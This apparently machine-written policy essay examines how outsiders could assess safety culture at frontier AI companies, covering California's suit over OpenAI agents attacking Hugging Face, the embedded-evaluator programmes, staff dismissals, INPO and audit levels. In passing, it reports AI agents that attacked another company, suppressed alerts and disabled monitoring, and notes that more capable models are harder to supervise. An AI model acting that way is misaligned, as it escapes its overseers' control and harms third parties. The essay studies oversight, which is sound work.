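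OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

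A list of incidents is weak evidence about culture on its own. Bonta knew about the attack when he described the culture behind it, so hindsight could have biased his account, as it could have biased the Snorre A investigations. The number of incidents also depends on how much testing a company does. If one developer loses control of an agent 80 times in 4 million test runs and another does so 20 times in 200,000, the first has four times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate (2 per 100,000 runs against 10). A useful comparison needs the number of runs and a definition of losing control that both companies use.

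Pusateri's reply has a weakness too. If every major lab has the same problem, these incidents do not show that OpenAI's culture is worse than its rivals'. But all the labs could have poor cultures, since they face the same competitive pressure.

The more persuasive part of Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand. His office alleges that the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight and in a flawed, exploitable environment. If the state can show that somebody had warned about the flaws and a manager went ahead to save time, that would be evidence about culture even if no attack had followed. According to Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026), a weaker source than the news agencies, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, which, if true, would be even more direct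 evidence.

A lawsuit can reveal evidence like this, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. The public then sees what its managers wrote before they knew the outcome. But each side's lawyers choose the messages that help their case, and companies that expect to be sued may put fewer doubts in writing. That would make it harder for anyone, including the company, to learn what went wrong.

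### Why openness can look like failure

Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Besides the 80 incidents, he cited its early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had not looked for these problems, or had not disclosed them, would have given him less to cite. But Bonta says OpenAI's lack of transparency still hides the full extent of its violations.

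Records of near misses can make a careful company look worse, because its staff report more of them. Public records add to the distortion, because a company can also hide incidents it knows about. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year, notices 90 per cent of them and discloses all of those, so the public hears about 36. A second developer has 100 incidents, notices half and discloses a tenth of those, so the public hears about five. The first developer would look worse and have a reason to disclose less.

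The Index has nearly the opposite bias. Because missing information earns no points, a company scores higher by publishing policies and answering questionnaires, regardless of what happens inside it. A company could look good on both measures by publishing excellent policies and few incidents, and outsiders could not tell from its record whether it had few incidents or had withheld some.

Incidents that outsiders discover independently can help them estimate how many a company has had in total. Suppose a company discloses 30 incidents, and affected businesses and security researchers find 10 without its help, six of which are also on the company's list. The company has disclosed 60 per cent of those 10. If it was equally open about the rest, the true total is about 30/0.6, or 50. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

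The estimate is probably too low for AI companies. A company has more reason to admit an incident when a victim already knows about it than when only its own staff do, so it may have disclosed well under 60 per cent of the incidents known only to staff. For the same reason, admitting an incident that nobody outside could have found is better evidence of a good culture than admitting one after a victim complains.

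## What an assessor needs inside an AI company

An assessor has to go inside a company to learn what public records leave out. Her findings depend heavily on the terms of her access. If the company chooses her interviewees and documents, even an honest and skilful assessor may write a flattering report.

### Six kinds of access

The assessor needs a full staff list, including contractors, people on leave and each person's team, so that she can draw her own sample. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think it handles warnings badly. If she interviews 20 people at random, she has about an 88 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 100. If managers nominate 20 colleagues they trust, the chance could be close to zero, even if nobody lies. A random sample of 20 would include, on average, only one member of a 50-person testing team, so she should also use the list to pick extra people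 from the teams that matter most.

The assessor has to interview employees in private. When a manager or a company lawyer is listening, people with bad news tend to become vague, while people with good news speak much as before, so more interviews do not cancel the bias. A manager can find out who has talked even from a calendar entry. One remedy is to interview everyone in the most important teams, so that managers cannot infer anything about a person from an invitation.

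An assessor can use internal messages and meeting records to check what people say in interviews against what they wrote before they expected an assessor. She needs to search the records herself, because a company that chooses the extracts will naturally offer the meeting where managers delayed a launch after staff objected, and she might never learn about four others where managers dismissed similar objections.

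Former staff can often speak more freely, because their old managers no longer decide their pay. The assessor needs a list of everyone who left in the past two or three years, since the company would mostly suggest people who left on good terms, and too many volunteers would be people who left on bad terms. She also needs a written promise that the company will not enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements against those who talk to her.

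An assessor also needs the right to follow unexpected leads, because a scope agreed in advance covers only the problems somebody anticipated. For example, while studying launch reviews, she may hear that engineers routinely switch off a monitoring system. If she needs permission to ask about it, her request will reveal that somebody told her, and the company can refuse or wait a week to agree while managers prepare an answer.

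Finally, an assessor needs the right to publish. Suppose ten assessments produce six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones, and the companies block three of the unfavourable ones. Six of the seven published reports would then be favourable, which is 86 per cent instead of 60, even if all seven are accurate.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend much of this access for audits of AI companies generally, including governance records, staff interviews and the freedom to adjust the scope as issues emerge. They list safety culture among the slow-moving subjects that auditors should examine in depth from time to time. Several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they also say that no auditor can yet rule out significant deception by the company under audit.

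### Six days of reading records at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside investigators read some of its internal records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

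They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

A culture assessor who used an AI tool to search all of a company's messages could get mostly false alarms. If 1,000 employees each send 40 messages on 250 working days, they produce 10 million a year. If 1,000 of those messages concern warnings that managers dismissed, and the tool finds 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, the assessor would receive 800 relevant messages and about 50,000 irrelevant ones. She would do better to start from particular decisions, such as the last three launches, and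 read everything that the people involved wrote about them.

The investigation also depended on a few insiders. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the investigators' main technical contact. An outsider with six days needs someone who knows where the records are and what the abbreviations mean. That person can steer the investigation or get into trouble for helping too much.

The investigators studied what the agents had done and did not assess OpenAI's culture. Their report does show that a company can give outsiders access to sensitive records within weeks of an incident, and that those outsiders can publish unwelcome findings. But the investigators could return only because OpenAI invited them.

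### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. They would be embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside an AI company for a period with access to internal systems or staff. The first four, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

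None of the four will assess safety culture. Their subjects are models and the safeguards around them:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing a scope.
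- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The newsletter thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The planned work closest to culture is a follow-up by Transluce in early 2027, which should cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. An assessor could learn a lot about the company's priorities from a few cases where the results were bad.

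In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argued that examining models alone is too narrow because, for many risks, a company's controls and working practices matter as much as the model does. One of its examples was how a company responds to concerning behaviour, which is a question about culture.

A test of models need not measure culture. But regulators may copy these terms for other assessments, and several of them would severely hamper a culture assessment.

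OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a nuisance for technical work, but it would be much worse for a culture assessment, because employees who come forward unasked are often the ones an assessor most needs to hear from, and the rule would reveal them to the company.

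The terms also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some sense for technical facts, since an engineer may misremember how the company trained a model. But if a tester says she is afraid to report a failed test, her statement is the evidence, and it would be odd to ask the company she is afraid of to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

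Assessors differ in how freely they can follow unexpected leads. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits Transluce to publishing what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This condition would be useful in any assessment, because a company has more reason to grant access if its refusals will be published. OpenAI also has to approve the members of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

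All four organisations expect to publish something. OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to that committee.

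According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI proposed in September that outside assessors give a company time to fix problems before they publish their findings. This is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignore warnings, especially if the company releases a model during the delay.

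OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between a company and its assessor. An assessor who hopes to work at the company next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, because a former employee may also be lenient with old colleagues.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what the investigation covers.

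OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it included some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

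Both descriptions can be accurate. A team that can query unreleased models has deep access to models but may have little access to the organisation. The critics are right about Altman's promise, and one of the assessors, Transluce, agrees, saying its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its own programme a month earlier, on 15 October. It has given six METR staff work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

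| | OpenAI's four assessments | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safeguards and monitoring | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management |
| Interviews | OpenAI approves the interviewees, and assessors can request others | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues |
| Internal systems | Selected models, data and records; no Slack, according to Von Arx | Tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
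| Publication | Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models | METR does not need Anthropic's approval |
| Redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
| Independence | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Evaluators should hold no equity and not depend on the company financially or operationally |

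These terms are much closer to what a culture assessor needs. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may assess safety practices as well as models, so METR could describe how managers treated a warning. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic holds other outside evaluators to tighter terms. Those at the lowest of its three levels, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

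But METR's task is to assess risk, and Anthropic has not commissioned an assessment of its safety culture. METR has no stated duty to survey staff or interview a random sample of them. Six people in an office will get to know the colleagues they work with, who may not be typical. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR, which is welcome, but they will also judge that encouragement by what happens to the first person who tells METR something embarrassing.

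### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. All three published their accounts on 8 October.

Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said the company told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

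Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, reported by Financial Express, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. They said they had acted in good faith while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. They also said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid and unsure what they could tell outside experts.

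OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it also said each had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside assessment.

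OpenAI did not publish details of the alleged violations, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. The public therefore does not know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. METR, which might know something about Korbak's conversations, declined to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that nobody usually enforced, and managers may have enforced it because they found these people troublesome. An assessor would want to see the investigation file and compare the three cases with how OpenAI treated other breaches of the same policies. If a well-liked engineer had shared similar information and received only a reminder, that would be evidence of retaliation. If OpenAI had also dismissed people in other teams for the same conduct,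 its account would be more convincing.

### How fear would bias the findings

The dismissals would bias a culture assessment even if OpenAI's account is correct. Other employees cannot see the file either. They know that two colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and that both say the company gave those contacts as the reason. An employee who wants to keep their job will say less to the next outsider.

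Suppose an assessor interviews five people who all know that managers improperly overruled a warning. If each has a 60 per cent chance of mentioning it, she has a 99 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, her chance of hearing about it falls to 41 per cent. These figures assume that the five decide independently, but colleagues often discuss what is safe to say, so they may all stay silent.

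Fear discourages criticism, but employees who think the company is careful can still say so without risk. The assessor therefore hears about as much praise as usual and much less criticism, and a company could get a better report because its staff had become more frightened.

The assessor can look for signs that staff are withholding information. If they criticise the company in an anonymous questionnaire but praise it in interviews, or if one team refuses interviews far more often than the others, she should report the difference as a finding. She could also compare how often researchers wrote to outside experts before and after the dismissals, though none of these checks would reveal what people decided not to tell her.

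A company with good grounds for dismissing someone can limit the damage by giving the person written reasons and letting somebody outside the management line review the file and publish a short conclusion. It can also tell staff exactly what they may discuss with an assessor, preferably with examples.

### Protecting the people who talk

Anonymity is the most direct protection, but it is difficult in small teams. A quotation about an argument over one launch may identify the speaker to everyone who was there. Averages can also identify people. If a team of six averages 3.5 on a question, and averages 4.0 after one member leaves and nobody else changes their answer, the person who left must have answered 1. An assessor can combine small teams, withhold repeated results for them, and report a pattern only when a document or a second person supports it.

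The company should also know as little as possible about who took part. This makes a ban on retaliation harder to enforce, because an employee who sues usually has to show that the employer knew about the interview. To address this, the assessor could keep the list of interviewees, and the company could tell her about every dismissal or demotion in the teams she studied. She could then check those names against her list and, with the employee's consent, ask for an independent review.

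Whistleblower law gives only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. If an employee covered by the Act shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The Act also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

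But the Act protects only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A private assessor isn't on that list, and a remark that launch dates always take priority would rarely count as reporting a specific danger. Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore not have been protected, although the concerns he says he raised inside OpenAI might have been, if they met the other conditions.

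American trade secrets law has a similar gap. It gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An assessor is usually neither, and most failings of safety culture break no law. A requirement for culture assessments would need to name the assessor as a protected recipient and make unenforceable any contract term that stops staff from answering the assessor's questions. Staff would still have to keep what they told the assessor from the press and competitors.

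### Secrets, security and staff privacy

Companies have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially valuable. Every extra laptop with access to a model is another target for thieves. An assessor who moves between rival developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other.

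These reasons apply less strongly to culture than to models. To judge whether managers listened to a tester, an assessor needs to know that the tester reported a failure three days before the company released the model. She doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training recipe. Where a technical secret does matter, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of the team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share sensitive material under controlled terms with financial auditors and potential buyers.

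A company should be able to redact customer data, security weaknesses and technical designs, but only if they are on a list fixed before the assessment starts. It should not be able to redact the fact that someone objected to a launch, or what happened to them afterwards. Someone outside the company should settle disputes over redactions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better placed to do this than the managers whose conduct is in question, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed.

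Staff privacy is the harder problem. Employees' messages include illnesses, pay disputes and unkind remarks about colleagues, and they did not write them for a stranger. If they learn that an assessor can read everything, they may move their frank conversations to private phones, where neither she nor a later investigator could find them. She could begin with the channels and documents in which the company discusses tests, incidents and launches, and open private messages only with the consent of someone in the conversation. She would miss some evidence, but would have a better chance of getting honest answers in interviews.

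## Who would qualify as an assessor

How frankly employees answer also depends on who is asking. Few people have both the competence and the independence that an assessor needs. Competence here means knowing how to assess a culture and understanding frontier AI well enough to follow what employees say. Independence means having nothing to gain or lose from the result.

Suppose a manager in a launch review dismisses a worrying test result, saying the test was badly designed. A specialist in safety culture may notice that the two most junior people in the room disagreed but said nothing. She can't tell whether the manager was right. An AI researcher can, but might not think to ask the junior staff why they kept quiet. The researcher who would understand the test best probably works for the company, used to work there, or hopes to, and so may not be independent.

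Many experts on frontier AI also own shares in the companies that build it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave these companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all such people would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar anyone who leads an audit from owning shares in the audited company, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. A recent employee could still join for a narrow technical task. In a culture assessment, that person might explain how the release process is meant to work but take no part in judging whether it works that way.

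In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, several large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open. She adds that technical evaluators understand models and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background is enough by itself. A culture assessment needs a further skill that neither group usually has.

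### The candidates compared

No candidate has a track record of assessing safety culture at frontier AI companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any such company's safety culture. The staff and budget figures below are their estimates from about December 2025.

| Candidate | Skills | Size | Funding | Ties to AI companies | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
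| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI) | Testing models | UK: over 100 technical staff; CAISI: substantially fewer resources | Taxpayers (UK: £66 million a year) | Need companies' cooperation; governments also buy and promote AI | By agreement, unless a law grants more |
| AI evaluation non-profits (METR, Apollo Research) | Testing models and judging risk | METR: 21–50 staff; Apollo: 15–20 | In this field, generally philanthropy and company payments | Depend on companies' goodwill | By contract |
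| Accounting and certification firms | Checking records and controls | From specialist firms to very large ones | Clients' fees | May sell the same client other services | By contract |
| Consultancies that assess culture in nuclear power or utilities | Interviews, surveys and observation | No reliable count | Clients' fees | Probably few so far | By contract |
| Industry peer-review body | Members' own expertise | None yet for AI developers' safety culture | Members' dues | Members own or oversee it | As a condition of membership |
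| Mixed team | Whatever its members bring | Formed for each assessment | Depends on who appoints it | Vary by member | Depends on who appoints it |

Evaluation non-profits are the obvious choice for anyone who wants an assessor soon, but they are small. METR has six staff working at Anthropic, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI also involves six. Based on estimates of each organisation's size, that would be 12 to 29 per cent of METR's staff and 30 to 40 per cent of Apollo's, though both may have grown since. Brundage's group estimates that specialised safety evaluation has a few hundred full-time staff in total, and most of them test models.

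Accounting firms have many more people and long experience of handling clients' confidential information, but they tend to check that procedures are in place rather than whether they work. An auditor might confirm that a company has a whistleblowing policy and that every employee has signed it, without finding out that nobody dares to use it.

Culture consultancies have the opposite strengths. They know how to compare what people say with what they do, and they can risk upsetting an AI company if most of their income comes from power stations. In the American nuclear industry, outsiders already help judge culture. The NRC describes an industry guideline that draws on the regulator, industry evaluations, external safety review boards and external members of a plant's own assessment team. But a consultant with 20 years' experience in control rooms may not know which disagreements at an AI company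 matter.

A team of both safety culture specialists and AI researchers seems best. Brundage and colleagues recommend that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists, because otherwise each team member can assume that someone else has checked. For a culture assessment, the lead should probably be the culture specialist, who can ask an AI researcher whether a test was badly designed. An AI researcher leading the assessment may not realize that people's silence is worth asking about.

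### How INPO works

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was formed after Chernobyl so that operators could share good practice and lessons, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

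INPO's members help write its performance standards and commit to meeting them. Its evaluators, who include staff from other plants, visit each plant and report to its chief executive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists tough language, numerical grades, confidentiality, follow-up and insurance rates among the things that hold members to account.

The grades are confidential, but their most important audience is other chief executives. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), they have to attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where those responsible for plants that performed poorly must answer for the results. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. A chief executive's attention is valuable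 in a culture assessment because research on injuries suggests that staff's view of management's commitment is the most informative part of a survey.

*Claims Journal* credits the involvement of executives and private peer review, rather than federal authority or penalties. That underrates the NRC, which regulated the plants throughout and could close them. In 1990 two members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine the NRC's relationship with INPO, noting that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work if it used them properly. GAO (1991) reported the results. The two bodies are still close, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

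Ellis also credits INPO's independence from its members. This independence is unusual because the members pay for INPO. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the industry oversees INPO but gave it ample authority to press individual members to change. The utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because regulation and the plants also changed over the same period. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities most of the credit. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, objects that INPO pursues safety culture regardless of cost, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

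### Peer review among competitors

Some of the conditions that helped INPO are missing in AI. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without gaining a competitive advantage. A Google engineer who sat in on OpenAI's launch reviews would learn what OpenAI planned to release and when. The assessment body could use retired staff or people from other industries instead, but they would lack much of the current expertise that makes peer review attractive.

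Utilities also share the cost of one another's accidents, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if damages from a major accident at any plant exceed that plant's private insurance. Aashish Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, argues that this gave operators a strong reason to monitor their peers. AI developers have no such arrangement, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic events and requiring them to insure against that liability. This would give insurers a reason to monitor each developer, but developers would probably monitor one another only if they shared the losses too.

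A disaster at one AI company could hurt the others through new laws or a loss of public trust, but smaller incidents may not. For example, California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face is against OpenAI alone, and a rival might gain customers from it.

Safety is also more profitable for a nuclear plant than for an AI developer. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that avoids trouble makes more money. An AI developer that delays a release to investigate a warning may simply lose sales. E&E found that even some new reactor companies doubt they need as much cooperation as INPO expects. Start-ups racing to build their first product have less to protect than a utility with 40 years of revenue ahead of it, and several AI developers look more like the start-ups.

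The missing regulator would be easier to create. Lawfare reported in 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal for a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. A peer-review organisation backed by such a regulator could threaten an uncooperative member with regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

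*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can make good use of companies' expertise. However, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility. They are wary of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, because it could leave the companies in control of their own standards.

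Developers could use a peer body to exchange lessons from near misses, where confidentiality helps people to be candid. But a regulator could not easily use the body's grades to judge compliance with a legal requirement. If a low grade could block a release, developers would have a reason to be less candid with their peers, and rivals would have a reason to give them low grades.

### Public or private assessors

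*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to work out when governments do the auditing themselves. It found that governments were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive, a combination the paper calls criticality. Public bodies also did more in concentrated markets, where there are fewer companies to check. Aviation regulators, for example, are heavily involved at every stage, while private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices.

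On this basis they want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. They would leave governance audits to private firms under public supervision, because these audits are more standardised and usually reveal less information that could harm the public.

Stein's group does not discuss culture assessments separately, but its criteria point to a different answer for them. The group considers auditors chosen by the company acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the procedure is standardised. Culture assessments meet neither condition, because the risks are uncertain and nobody has a standard method for assessing an AI developer's culture. Checking is also laborious, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A public body should therefore at least appoint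 the assessor, even if the assessor works for a private firm.

The comparison shows how governments have arranged audits, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well those arrangements work. They assume that auditing works better when the auditor's characteristics suit the risks.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and AI changes faster than most agencies can. They also prefer not to concentrate power over AI in one institution. Under their proposal, the government would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. A government also has its own interests, since it may buy a company's models or want that company to beat foreign rivals.

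A public assessor might offer employees slightly better legal protection than a private one. California's whistleblower law lets certain staff report to certain authorities, and a federal institute could count as one of them.

Stein's group estimates that a public body would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. Culture assessments would need only a small part of that staff. If a team of eight spent three months a year on each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, the work would take 18 full-time people (9 × 8 × 0.25). Finding 18 people with the right mix of skills would still be difficult, but the agency could be far smaller than an aviation regulator.

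### Four levels of assurance

Auditors need to tell readers how far to trust their audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in her conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss | Estimated cost |
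|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
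| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor tests one AI system and relies heavily on what the company tells her. At the second, she interviews staff in several departments and checks whether they follow the written policy when they make decisions. At the third, she may examine any system, process or decision and watch major decisions as they happen. The fourth level is meant to convince even a hostile government and includes unannounced inspections by several independent teams.

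Brundage's group recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it considered the two higher levels not yet feasible but thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment.

A company-wide safety culture assessment first appears among the methods for AAL-3, so a regulator that required only an AAL-2 audit might get some useful interviews but no proper assessment of culture. But much of what makes AAL-3 hard is technical, such as proving that a company has not secretly trained a model. An assessor does not need that proof to find out how the company treated the last person who objected to a launch. A regulator could therefore require a culture assessment now, alongside an AAL-2 audit.

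The group also matches how often each subject is checked to how fast it changes. Software can monitor a model's behaviour continuously, a new release or a serious incident can trigger a review, and slower-moving subjects such as culture get a deep assessment every six or twelve months. The IAEA considers two to three years typical for nuclear plants. The shorter interval suits companies that hire quickly, but employees may tire of answering the same questions twice a year.

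### Safeguards against a friendly assessor

An assessor can lose her independence if she wants another contract, a job at the company, or continued access to its models. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to observe cooling-off periods and disclose their financial ties to AI companies. Audit firms would also have to keep their consulting work strictly separate from their audits and avoid relying on one client for much of their income.

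The last rule is difficult to follow in such a small industry. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers, and earned the same from each, would need ten clients to keep each one at 10 per cent. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and one firm is unlikely to audit them all. Brundage's group accepts that the limit for AI may have to be higher. A firm with plenty of clients outside AI would not have this problem, which is another argument for using consultancies from other industries.

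Companies could also shop around for a lenient assessor. Suppose five assessors are available, and each has a 30 per cent chance of giving a mediocre company a good report. If a regulator picks one at random, the company has a 30 per cent chance of a good report. If the company can sound out all five and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 83 per cent (1 − 0.7^5), assuming the five judge independently.

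Brundage and colleagues hope that standard contracts will discourage this. Such contracts would stop assessors from winning business by asking for less access, but they could still win it by judging the company generously. To prevent that, someone other than the company has to choose the assessor.

One proposed accreditation scheme has a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and extra certificates for specialists. The suggested specialisms include biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment, but not safety culture. A certificate in safety culture could require candidates to judge the same interviews and documents separately. If qualified candidates reached very different conclusions, that would reveal a problem with the method before it harmed any company.

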